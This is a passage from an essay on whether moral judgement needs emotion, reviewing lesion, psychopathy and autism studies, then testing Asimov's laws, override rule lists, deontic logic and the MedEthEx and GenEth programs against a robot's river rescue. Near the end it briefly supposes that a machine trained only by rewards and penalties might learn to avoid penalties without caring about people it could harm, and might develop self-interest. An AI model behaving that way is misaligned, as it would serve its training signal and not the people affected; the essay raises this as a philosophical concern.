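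Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides of the brain. All had acquired the damage as adults, through tumour surgery or a burst aneurysm. Their intelligence was generally intact, but their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures. Five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had a milder loss. The study compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered 50 questions about whether they would do one thing to achieve another. Of these, 18 were non-moral, 11 were impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 were personal ones.

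The groups gave similar answers to the non-moral questions, the impersonal dilemmas, and eight of the personal dilemmas, which the researchers called low-conflict. All six patients said no to all eight, including one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The groups differed only on the 13 high-conflict dilemmas, such as smothering the crying baby, where the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group.

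This result fits Greene's account better than Haidt's. Independent readers had rated the low-conflict dilemmas about as emotional as the high-conflict ones, so if verdicts always depended on feeling, the patients should have answered both kinds abnormally. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on norms they already knew. One norm forbids harming people and another favours the greatest overall welfare. Both rule out abandoning the baby, but they conflict over smothering it, and without the usual recoil the patients may decide by the number of lives saved. It seems that people can judge an act wrong without a normal emotional reaction to it, at least if they learned the norms before they lost the reaction.

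The patients still had some emotions, however. In a bargaining game, people with this kind of damage turned down unfair offers of money unusually often, apparently because they could not control their anger.

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found a shift in the other direction. They gave the same fifty questions to eleven healthy men and five men with damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and the imagining of scenes. Again the groups differed only on the high-conflict dilemmas. The patients said yes to 33.8% of these and the healthy men to 65.0%. Most of the patients said they followed a gut aversion to harming anybody, and they tended not to picture the scenes. The healthy men described a similar aversion but had also pictured the scenes vividly and worked out when a killing might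 be excusable.

McCormick and colleagues conclude that people normally combine the aversion with an imagined future, and that hippocampal damage leaves them relying on the aversion. The patients did have stronger skin responses than the healthy men, but they had them for every type of question, including non-moral ones such as one about harvesting turnips, so they may just have been more tense.

The two studies look less consistent when compared. McCormick and colleagues report an approval rate of 70.5% for the vmPFC patients, or odds of 2.39 to 1. Dividing those odds by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 0.51 to 1 for the healthy group in the same study, or a rate of about 34%.

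| Study | Patients who said yes | Healthy people who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Koenigs and colleagues (vmPFC) | 70.5% | about 34% |
| McCormick and colleagues (hippocampus) | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The healthy men in London answered much like the brain-damaged patients in Iowa, and the brain-damaged men in London answered like the healthy Iowans. This may be partly because McCormick's participants were all men, who tend to approve of such killings more often than women do. With so few people in each group, chance may explain much of the rest. The vmPFC finding is based on more than six people, though. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results from other vmPFC patients, from people with frontal head injuries and from people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often destroys empathy.

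### Less feeling, and more

Even without a brain injury, some people have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. This trait, called alexithymia, often comes with less empathy. In a paper on alexithymia, people with more of the trait were more likely to approve of personally harming someone to save others, and their lower concern for the victim explained the link. Brain scans reported in *Cold or calculating?* fit this pattern, since people who approved of such harm had less activity in a region that the researchers connect with aversion to harming.

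People can evidently reach normal moral judgements through an unusual mixture of feelings. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2016) found that adults with autism judged sacrificial dilemmas normally overall, but only because two tendencies cancelled out. Alexithymia made people more willing to approve of the harm, because they felt less concern for the victim, while other autistic traits made them less willing, because they found such situations more distressing.

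If feeling drives moral judgement, adding a feeling should change the judgement. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often", and then had them read short stories. People judged wrongdoing more harshly when the story contained their word. Some even condemned a student council member for choosing discussion topics that would interest both students and professors. Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) reported that a foul smell or a filthy desk could also make people's moral judgements harsher.

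Later work has not supported such a general effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies of disgust from an unrelated source and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. In 2020, eleven laboratories repeated an experiment in which a bitter drink had reportedly made people judge more harshly, and found no such effect among more than 1,100 participants. These results count against the view that any stray feeling can tip a moral judgement. They leave open whether disgust at the act itself matters, because a person can discount a bad smell as irrelevant to the story.

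### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, and antisocial behaviour. If moral judgement requires feeling, psychopaths should be bad at moral judgement. James Blair (1995) tested this with a distinction that most young children can make. They think hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. Blair compared ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals with ten other patients there. The psychopaths largely failed to distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare.

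However, the men mistakenly treated breaches of the rules as seriously as hitting somebody, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. This may be because men who hoped for release wanted to sound strict.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) changed the task so that calling every act a moral wrong would no longer work. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list.

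The philosopher Neil Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, is less impressed, pointing out that telling people the proportion makes the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, and a clever person can learn how others use the word "moral" without sharing their outlook. The part of the psychopathy score that measures emotional deficits did predict worse performance, as Blair's theory would suggest.

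Studies using sacrificial dilemmas have produced equally mixed results. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 of Greene's dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal convictions. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. Yet all three groups judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones, and their answers did not differ significantly. Cima and colleagues conclude that people do not need normal emotions to judge these dilemmas normally.

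A sample of fourteen people is too small to support that conclusion. On eight of the eleven dilemmas in which a personal harm would benefit others, the psychopaths approved of the harm more often on average than the other groups, and on four of them the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. A larger study might have found those differences statistically significant.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. In the unpublished studies, the correlation was only 0.03. Psychopathy therefore seems to make a small difference to how people score on the tests that psychologists normally use.

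Those tests may not measure what psychopaths find hardest. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports studies that measured judgements about injuring people and about frightening them separately. Psychopathic traits had little effect on judgements about injury, but people with more of them were more tolerant of causing fear. Most adults can say that breaking someone's arm is wrong because they have heard it all their lives. Seeing what is wrong with a quiet threat may take more sensitivity to the person being threatened.

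It is also unclear how little psychopaths feel. City St George's' *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* (2026) describes a review of 66 studies of 5,711 people, in which 89% of the tests failed to show that people with psychopathic traits had less empathy than others. Studies, especially small ones, can miss a real deficit. But if many psychopaths have fairly ordinary empathy, their fairly ordinary moral judgements are weak evidence about whether judgement needs feeling.

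### Judging an act wrong without caring

Cima's title reflects one side of an old philosophical dispute. Motivational internalists think that judging an act wrong always involves some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to be a decent person, which not everybody has. Hume's argument for sentimentalism depends on something like internalism. If a psychopath can sincerely judge that theft is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, then internalism is false and Hume's argument lacks a premise it needs.

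A few studies have tried to separate what people judge acceptable from what they say they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) studied French university students with different levels of psychopathic traits. Students with high levels were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to judge it acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites another study with the same pattern, along with evidence that people high in psychopathy find moral conflicts less unpleasant. These people seem to judge the act as others do but feel less bound by that judgement, although they were only predicting what they would do.

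Internalists can reply that someone who is unmoved has not really made the judgement. The British philosopher R. M. Hare noted that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, to report what others think. An atheist can say that eating pork is forbidden and mean only that a religion forbids it. A psychopath who calls theft wrong may likewise mean only that other people think it is.

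This reply is partly testable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves. This gives internalists some support, because a person who finds an act acceptable is not judging it wrong while remaining unmoved.

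Externalists have a clearer case in people with brain damage. Adina Roskies (2003) argued that people with vmPFC damage still understand moral terms and can still correctly say which acts are wrong, but often lack the motivation that normally follows. They made ordinary moral judgements for decades before their injuries, so it would be odd if their moral words had since lost their meaning. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) replied that answers about imaginary strangers don't show that a patient can judge "I ought not to do this" in the middle of an argument at work. Elliot, who could list good options but not settle on one, might lack that kind of judgement.

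Experiments are unlikely to settle the dispute, because many internalists hold that a moral judgment requires only *some* motivation. Someone may judge a theft wrong, feel a faint reluctance and steal anyway, and an observer could not tell that reluctance from none. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), weakened the claim further by applying it only to people who are practically rational, so someone with depression, and perhaps someone with a brain injury, could judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

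But if a moral judgement is just a verdict that an act is wrong, psychopaths and vmPFC patients make many of them. Internalists who deny this must hold that a moral judgement also requires some motivation to act on the verdict. By that standard, a machine that sorted every act correctly but was not motivated to avoid the wrong ones would not be making moral judgements either. A machine with a built-in goal might meet that standard, as it might meet Hume's.

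### From the footbridge to the river

Almost all of this evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, whereas the crash called for a rescue. If Spooner would have tried to save Sarah out of tenderness towards a child in danger, he would have been acting on a different feeling from the alarm Greene describes. A person could lose one of these feelings without losing the other.

Bradley Thomas, Katie Croft and Daniel Tranel (2011) studied something somewhat closer to this kind of partiality. Some of their dilemmas involved harming a relative to save a group of strangers, and people with vmPFC damage were again more willing than others to do this. Feeling may therefore help to protect the people we are close to when sacrificing them would save more people. But Sarah was a stranger to everyone at the river, and those dilemmas still involved doing harm.

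People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas are also a poor guide to how they act. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) showed participants an electric shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They told participants that the five mice would receive a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Only 16% let the five take the shock, compared with 34% of people who just read about the situation. Participants' earlier answers to written dilemmas did not predict what they did.

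A better test of Spooner's claim would be to have vmPFC patients and healthy people choose between rescuing an adult and rescuing a child, while lowering the child's chance of survival step by step. If the healthy people kept choosing the child at odds where the patients had switched to the adult, feeling would be part of why people choose the child. Showing that they were right to follow that feeling would take a further argument.

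## Do people need an emotional history to learn morality?

The vmPFC patients who answer most moral questions normally all grew up with working emotions. Elliot was 35 when surgeons removed his tumour, and he had already been through three decades of scoldings, apologies and embarrassment. He could lose much of the feeling and keep what it had taught him. A child with the same injury might never learn those lessons. The difference between early and late injury is the closest human evidence there is on whether a machine can make moral decisions without an emotional history, since a machine has had no such childhood.

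### Two children who did not learn

In 1999, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had lived with prefrontal brain damage since infancy. One was a 20-year-old woman who was run over by a car at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but at three she hardly responded when her parents scolded or punished her. By 14 she needed residential treatment. She stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and attacked people. The other was a 23-year-old man who had surgery for a brain tumour at three months. His problems were mild until he left school, when he ran up large debts, stole clumsily and sometimes assaulted people. Each had a child and neglected it, and neither showed guilt about anything.

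Their upbringing does not explain this. Both came from stable middle-class homes with college-educated parents who spent a lot of time with them, and their siblings turned out well. Low intelligence does not explain it either, because both performed normally on tests of general knowledge, language, memory and arithmetic.

The researchers gave both patients an interview developed by Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who thought that moral reasoning develops in stages. In its best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The interviewer scores the reasons people give, not whether they approve of the theft. At Kohlberg's lowest level, people think about punishment and their own advantage. At the middle level, they think about what others expect and what the law requires, and at the highest level, they think about principles. Both patients reasoned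 at the lowest level, mainly about how to avoid punishment. Most people leave that level by early adolescence.

They also played Damasio's card game. Two of the decks paid $100 a card, and the other two paid $50. But every ten cards from the $100 decks also carried $1,250 in penalties, so players lost $250 overall, while ten cards from the $50 decks carried only $250 in penalties, so players gained $250. Like patients injured as adults, the two never came to prefer the $50 decks and did not sweat in anticipation of a risky choice, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

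But people whose brains were damaged in adulthood still know the rules of social life and can reason about the Heinz dilemma like other adults. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 of them. They generally did not steal or attack anyone, and their bad decisions mainly hurt themselves. The group concluded that the two patients whose damage came earlier in life may never have acquired the moral knowledge that the others could still recall.

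The two cases do not isolate the effects of vmPFC damage. The woman had damage to the vmPFC on both sides, but the man's damage was entirely on the right and extended well beyond the vmPFC.

### More patients, and a better question

*The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) had already described two similar adults, G.K. and M.H. Each had damage to both frontal lobes, G.K. since his first week of life and M.H. since a car accident at age four. M.H., whose IQ was 78, said Heinz should not steal the drug because he would end up in jail. G.K., whose IQ was 96, gave a more mature answer, that Heinz should steal it because human life matters more than money. But asking G.K. only about Heinz would have missed his problem, which showed when he talked about a vulnerable woman he had made pregnant. His main worry was that her father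 might kill him.

*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) covers all seven suitable patients on Iowa's register whose prefrontal damage occurred before birth or up to the age of five. Six had severe social problems, and five of those six had broadly normal intelligence. The seventh, a girl with damage on the right side, got on well at school. In a comparison group of seven people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain, nobody had more than mild social problems. Two of the prefrontal patients appear to be the patients from 1999, so the studies are not independent. The psychologist who rated everyone's behaviour also knew the purpose of the study.

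Kohlberg's interview measures how well people justify themselves, which depends partly on how well they talk. In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) asked for a yes or no instead, using the fifty questions that Koenigs and colleagues had given to patients with brain damage in adulthood. Eight people had vmPFC damage from the age of 16 or earlier, and nine had early damage elsewhere (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer*). For comparison, the researchers reused the 2007 answers of the patients with adult damage and the healthy people.

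The most important questions were about selfish acts, such as lying on a CV, cheating on taxes or pushing an annoying boss off a building. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), people with early vmPFC damage said yes to these acts significantly more often than any other group. Those whose damage occurred before age five said yes most often. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts about as firmly as healthy people.

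The early-damage group answered normally when asked, for example, whether to lie to save other people from physical harm. Taber-Thomas and his colleagues inferred that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own. They think children normally learn how to weigh the two from small incidents. When a child grabs a toy, its owner gets angry or cries, and a parent may tell the child off. The vmPFC helps the child connect grabbing with something unpleasant, and losing the vmPFC later does not undo this learning.

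But the questions took the form "Would you … in order to …?", and people can say yes while knowing the act is wrong. The French students with psychopathic traits showed this gap between what they would do and what they judged acceptable. So the early-damage patients may lack moral motivation more than moral judgement. Their poor answers about the Heinz dilemma suggest their judgement suffers too, although G.K.'s was respectable.

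Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that the earlier the damage, the worse people tend to do on moral tests. Their summary puts all four patients from 1990 and 1999 at Kohlberg's lowest level, but G.K. reached the middle one. The results for injuries in adolescence were mixed. Teenagers with head injuries differed from their peers more in how well they could explain their choices than in the choices themselves. The researchers also warn that studies of early injury have mostly scored people's reasons, while studies of damage to particular regions have mostly recorded their choices. *Arrested development* is therefore unusually valuable, since it put the same questions to both groups, but its findings come from eight patients.

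### What did the injury take away?

The sample is small, and it may also be unrepresentative. Price's patients came to psychiatrists because their behaviour was so bad, and people with similar injuries who live quietly may never come to anyone's notice.

It is also unclear whether a lack of emotion was the problem. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, review experiments in which adults with vmPFC damage had trouble learning things unrelated to morality. They struggled to learn which of two decks won more often, and to adjust when the decks swapped roles. In one experiment, they kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. A child with these difficulties would be slow to learn from the consequences of any action, including hitting people. Neither of the 1999 patients improved normally with practice on a planning puzzle. Elizabeth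 Finger and her colleagues found something comparable in children with psychopathic traits, whose vmPFC responded abnormally when a mistake brought punishment, even in a task with no victim.

If the patients lacked feeling for other people, their histories support the sceptic who thinks a machine without feeling will also fail to learn morality. If they lacked the ability to learn from reward and punishment, their histories support the sceptic much less, because engineers can already build systems that learn from feedback. A weakness of the learning explanation is that the 1999 patients had learned to read and spell at a normal level, which children also do partly through praise and correction.

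Early damage may also affect other parts of the brain. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* raises the possibility that distant regions need a healthy vmPFC to develop normally. Another explanation it gives, closer to the idea of an emotional history, is that people with later damage can compensate with experience they gained beforehand. Other people's reactions probably make things worse. Williams, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, point out that people with brain injuries often alienate those around them and so get fewer chances to learn from social feedback. For example, a child nobody wants to play with misses many of the incidents that teach other children to share.

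The brain seems unable to compensate well for early frontal damage. Price and colleagues compare their patients with children who suffer severe damage to the left hemisphere before age five. Most of those children still learn to speak almost normally, though the same damage would leave an adult with severe and lasting language problems. Early frontal damage, by contrast, appears to be worse than late damage.

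All these patients had attentive parents and occasions for remorse, but they lacked some of the capacity for emotional learning. An experiment in Romania came closer to varying emotional history itself. In the early 2000s, researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned 136 young children from orphanages to foster families or the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) assessed callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and concern for others, when the children were about 12. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than children who had not. Boys in the foster care group had fewer than boys in the usual care group, and the difference seemed to depend on how well their carers had responded to their distress. The researchers found no such benefit for girls, and they measured callousness, not moral judgement. Still, the experiment is better evidence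 than any brain injury that early attachment affects whether a child comes to care about other people.

### How another child's tears might teach

Blair proposed a mechanism for this kind of learning in his 1995 paper comparing psychopaths with other patients. Drawing on reports that some animals break off an attack when their opponent submits, as a dog may when another dog bares its throat, he suggested that people respond similarly to signs of distress. When a small child hits another and the victim cries, the crying is unpleasant and interrupts the attack. After several such episodes, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too, even when the teacher is out of the room. Talking in class makes nobody cry, so the child still thinks it is wrong only because a rule forbids it. Blair later gave up the idea of a special reflex. In his revised account, other people's fear and sadness act as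 punishments, and the child learns from them roughly as it learns from a burnt finger.

*Cultivating conscience* reports that children of three and four consistently judge hitting wrong in different settings, long before they can reason about principles. This timing fits the idea that moral learning depends on emotion. Studies of psychopaths provide some further support. Blair and colleagues (1997) found that psychopaths' skin responded less than other prisoners' to pictures of people in distress, but normally to threatening pictures. In one experiment in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, 40 adults considered remarks such as "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits were less likely to say that such remarks would frighten them, which helped to explain why they judged the remarks more acceptable. However, an experiment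 with adults can't show how they learned to make these judgments, and later studies have not consistently confirmed another of Blair's findings, that psychopaths confuse moral wrongs with breaches of convention.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols pointed out that the theory doesn't explain how children tell wrongdoing from other causes of distress. The distress of earthquake victims upsets us, but we don't conclude that anybody has done wrong. A nurse who gives vaccinations makes children cry, as a bully does, so an aversion to causing tears would not by itself tell a child that only the bully is doing wrong. Nichols thought that children also need rules about which harms are forbidden, and that feeling makes those rules seem more serious than rules about talking in class. The tax question in *Arrested development* raises a related problem, because nobody cries when a stranger underpays their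 tax. Either the aversion spreads to acts with no visible victim, or children learn in some other way that cheating is wrong.

Babies may have some moral preferences before they could have learned them from hurting anyone. *Cultivating conscience* cites experiments in which infants preferred helpful puppets to ones that hindered others, either looking longer at the helpers or reaching for them. This evidence is now weaker, because when 37 laboratories in the ManyBabies project repeated the puppet experiment, only about half of the infants chose the helper, as they would by chance.

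Children also seem to learn morality through more than one kind of feeling. Grazyna Kochanska (1997) followed children from toddlerhood to the age of five. Among timid children, those whose mothers used gentle discipline developed a stronger conscience. Discipline made little difference to fearless children, who developed a stronger conscience if they had a warm and secure relationship with their mother. A fearless child may behave well to avoid spoiling a relationship they enjoy. This is still emotional learning, but it comes from affection rather than from seeing someone else upset.

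### Conscience and autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that empathy is not what makes someone a moral agent. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling. If moral concern depended on empathy, she reasoned, they should resemble psychopaths. Yet many are conscientious, some unusually so. They work out what fairness requires, stick to it even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and are dismayed to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concluded that they are moved by a concern to do what there is good reason to do, much as Kant described, and that psychopaths lack this concern. A machine seems more likely to follow an argument than to be upset by a crying child, so her conclusion would encourage defenders of machine morality.

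Kennett's account of autistic empathy conflates understanding a feeling with caring about it. Someone may fail to notice that a friend is upset and still care a great deal once the friend explains. Blair (1999) found that autistic children's skin responded to pictures of distressed people much as other children's did, and he had earlier found that autistic children could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. By his theory, then, they had what they needed to learn morality. Geoff Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned people while someone close to them was in pain, and found that weaker empathic responses were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton (2012) added that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people. Autism is therefore a poor example of morality without fellow feeling.

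Victoria McGeer (2008) accepted that many autistic people are conscientious but suggested that this comes instead from a strong desire for order and a dislike of seeing rules broken, which are also feelings. Kennett reasonably answers that a person who only loved order would mind a misplaced book as much as a cruel remark, and would not give up a rule on hearing a good argument against it. Some of the people she has in mind do give up rules because of such arguments.

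A sentimentalist can accept everything Kennett says about these people and still argue that their morality depends on emotion. Hume held that some passions are calm, causing so little disturbance that we notice them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. A steady concern to do the right thing could be one of these passions. This reply is hard to refute, but it weakens the sentimentalist's claim. If anything that reliably moves a person counts as a passion, then saying that morality needs passion is just saying that it needs motivation.

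Even if Kennett is right about empathy, her examples do not show that people can learn morality without an emotional history. The autistic adults she describes had loved their families, been frightened and felt hurt long before they thought about fairness. Nobody has found a conscientious adult who had no feelings as a child.

### From children to machines

People probably normally learn to give weight to others partly through feeling, and explicit teaching seems to be a poor replacement. The parents of the 1999 patients presumably explained many times why stealing is wrong. But this doesn't show that every learner must learn morality this way, because these patients were human beings with one part of the usual system damaged and most of the rest intact. They still wanted money, got angry and hated being told what to do.

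Children start out with strong self-interest, and much of moral education teaches them to take other people's interests seriously. The patients with early damage went wrong mainly where their own interests were at stake, but they answered like everyone else when a lie would only protect others. A machine need not begin with a child's self-interest. The robot at the river had nothing to gain from saving either Spooner or Sarah, so it had no selfish impulse for guilt or sympathy to restrain. It may not have needed the lesson these patients missed, whatever else it needed to choose well.

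A sceptic should answer that a machine can lack selfishness and still have no concern for others, as a pocket calculator does. Feelings help make other people's welfare matter to a child, but a machine would need another source of concern, such as a goal written by its designers or values learned from human text. A machine might also develop something like self-interest, since much of what people write is about getting what they want. And if developers train a system only by rewarding some answers and penalising others, it might learn to avoid penalties without learning to care about the people it could harm.

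A machine without an emotional history might be rather like G.K., who told his interviewers that human life is sacred and that God put everyone on earth to help everyone out. To find out whether he believed this, they would have had to watch what he did when helping someone meant giving something up and nobody would punish him for refusing.

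## Can written rules settle cases their authors did not foresee?

Unlike G.K., who could state good principles but did not live by them, a rule-based system applies its rules every time, even where the people who wrote them would have wanted something else. It may also have no answer when two rules conflict.

### Asimov's laws at the river

The robot at the crash injured nobody, but Asimov's First Law also forbids letting someone come to harm through inaction. The robot seems to break that clause whichever person it leaves. If a robot busy rescuing someone doesn't count as inactive, the law permits either rescue but doesn't determine which one the robot should make. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as thought experiments in design and gives two people in equal danger as an example of deadlock within the First Law.

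The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and Spooner ordered the robot to save Sarah. Obeying him would have meant letting him drown, which breaks the First Law, so perhaps the order had no force. But disobeying him broke the First Law too. Perhaps an order conflicts with the First Law only if the robot could keep that law by disobeying. In that case Spooner's order was valid, and the robot should have gone to Sarah.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

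The second reading better fits the purpose of the exception, which is presumably to stop people from using robots to do harm. The film's laws may therefore support Spooner. The Third Law, on self-preservation, ranks below the other two and doesn't help.

None of the laws contains the rule the robot followed, which was to save the likelier survivor. To get that rule, a designer would have to replace the ban on allowing harm with an instruction to allow as little as possible. That instruction would send the robot to Spooner, who was likelier to survive. Asimov made similar repairs. Clarke quotes a later story in which robots "go by numbers" because judging people's talents would take too long, and a novel in which they choose unpredictably between equal evils. The robot in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), the first story to state all three laws, had no such method for settling a conflict. A weak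 order drew it towards a pool of selenium and an unusually strong Third Law drove it away, so it ran in circles where the two balanced.

### Adding exceptions

Suppose the designers replaced the three laws with a list of rules and priorities. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use a logic for such lists that the philosopher John Horty developed. Each rule links a fact to an obligation, and the obligation holds unless a rule with higher priority requires something incompatible. The designers might begin with two rules:

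```
RESCUE: if x is in danger and the robot can reach x, rescue x
ODDS:   if the robot can rescue x or y but not both,
        and x is likelier to survive, rescue x and not y
ODDS overrides RESCUE
```

RESCUE alone improves on the First Law. In Horty's logic, the rule yields two consistent sets of obligations, one that includes rescuing Spooner and one that includes rescuing Sarah. Both sets imply that the robot must rescue one or the other. Baum and colleagues have their agent pick a set at random. The tie-breaker, ODDS, requires an estimate of each person's chances and sends the robot to Spooner.

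After the public outcry, the designers add an exception for children:

```
CHILD: if x is a child and y is an adult, rescue x and not y
CHILD overrides ODDS
```

The robot now needs a definition of a child and a way to recognise one in a sinking car. It will also abandon Spooner for a girl with no chance of survival, so the rule needs a minimum. Spooner's remark that 11% was more than enough doesn't settle what that minimum should be.

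The designers then remember that Spooner was shouting:

```
WAIVER: if y is competent and asks the robot to save x instead,
        rescue x and not y
WAIVER overrides CHILD
```

This requires a concept of competent consent, which doctors and judges find hard to apply even in a quiet hospital. It also brings back the original problem. If a husband and wife are drowning and each shouts at the robot to save the other, WAIVER requires it to save both and to leave both. The designers could add that opposing waivers cancel out, but they would then have to decide what happens if the husband is panicking and the wife is calm.

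Each new rule can conflict with every existing one. The German ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving, which make 190 pairs. Most pairs will never conflict, and a single ranking of the rules can settle many of the conflicts that do arise. Courts have also refined laws case by case for centuries, with reasonable success. But a court can hear arguments about a new case before deciding it, while a robot has only a few seconds.

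### The logic of duty

Horty's system is a kind of deontic logic, which studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded its modern form in 1951. In the standard version, nothing impossible can be obligatory, and if two acts are each obligatory, so is doing both. If the robot has two duties of rescue and cannot fulfil both, these rules therefore produce a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could derive a duty to do anything, such as wash a car.

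Later versions, such as Horty's, avoid this by letting one norm give way to another, but they still have other difficulties. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) mentions paradoxes and trouble with context. In one well-known paradox, nobody ought to commit murder, but anyone who does ought to do it gently. Smith is going to murder Jones, so he ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, so the standard logic implies that Smith ought to murder Jones.

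The answers are also coarse. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that such systems classify acts as permitted, forbidden or obligatory, with no degrees of compliance. A robot also needs the facts to determine which norms apply. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) therefore combines a logic of obligation with a logic of belief, so that norms can depend on what an agent believes, including what it believes about other norms.

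Deontic logic can handle a new case only after someone has described it in the logic's vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no term for asking not to be saved, the robot can reason without error and still leave Spooner's shout out of its decision.

### Learning to weigh duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) thought we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not injuring them, and that each can give way to a stronger one. He gave no formula for deciding which is stronger. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, call this the "decision principle problem". Their Philosophy Now article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes a solution inspired by John Rawls, which is to generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the result on further cases and repeat the process.

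Anderson, Anderson and Armen built MedEthEx, a program for cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or challenge it. The dilemma involved 18 possible combinations of three duties. From the right answers to four of them, the program derived a principle that covered the other 14. Sharkey (2017) reports the principle in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* It says that the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forfeit a great deal of benefit. MedEthEx learned this principle from examples, but the result is a written rule that anyone can read and criticise.

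The program had never seen those 14 combinations, but its designers had chosen the duties that made them up. Spooner's case includes things they left out. His shout may not have been fully autonomous, and accepting it would probably have killed him, so the principle seems to favour challenging it. But challenging a patient means trying to change their mind, and there was no time for that in the river. The principle also covers only one patient, so it can't take Sarah into account.

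A later program, GenEth, derives principles for other fields through a dialogue with ethicists. In one test, ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or 88%. Anderson and Anderson argue in *GenEth* that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles machines follow. This is a sensible safeguard, but it provides little guidance when ethicists disagree, as they do about choices like the one between Spooner and Sarah. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) claimed only that a machine can learn and use such a principle "at least in a limited domain".

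### Predicting the consequences

Another approach is to predict the consequences of each possible action and choose the least harmful. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* notes that this has practical appeal because a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

The Bristol robot that lost both H-bots worked this way. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole. Every half-second, the rescuing robot's software simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and rated the danger of each move to everyone. In the paper's simplified example, a safe outcome scores 0, a slow collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If every move left the human equally safe, the robot chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose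 the move least dangerous for the human, even if this meant a collision.

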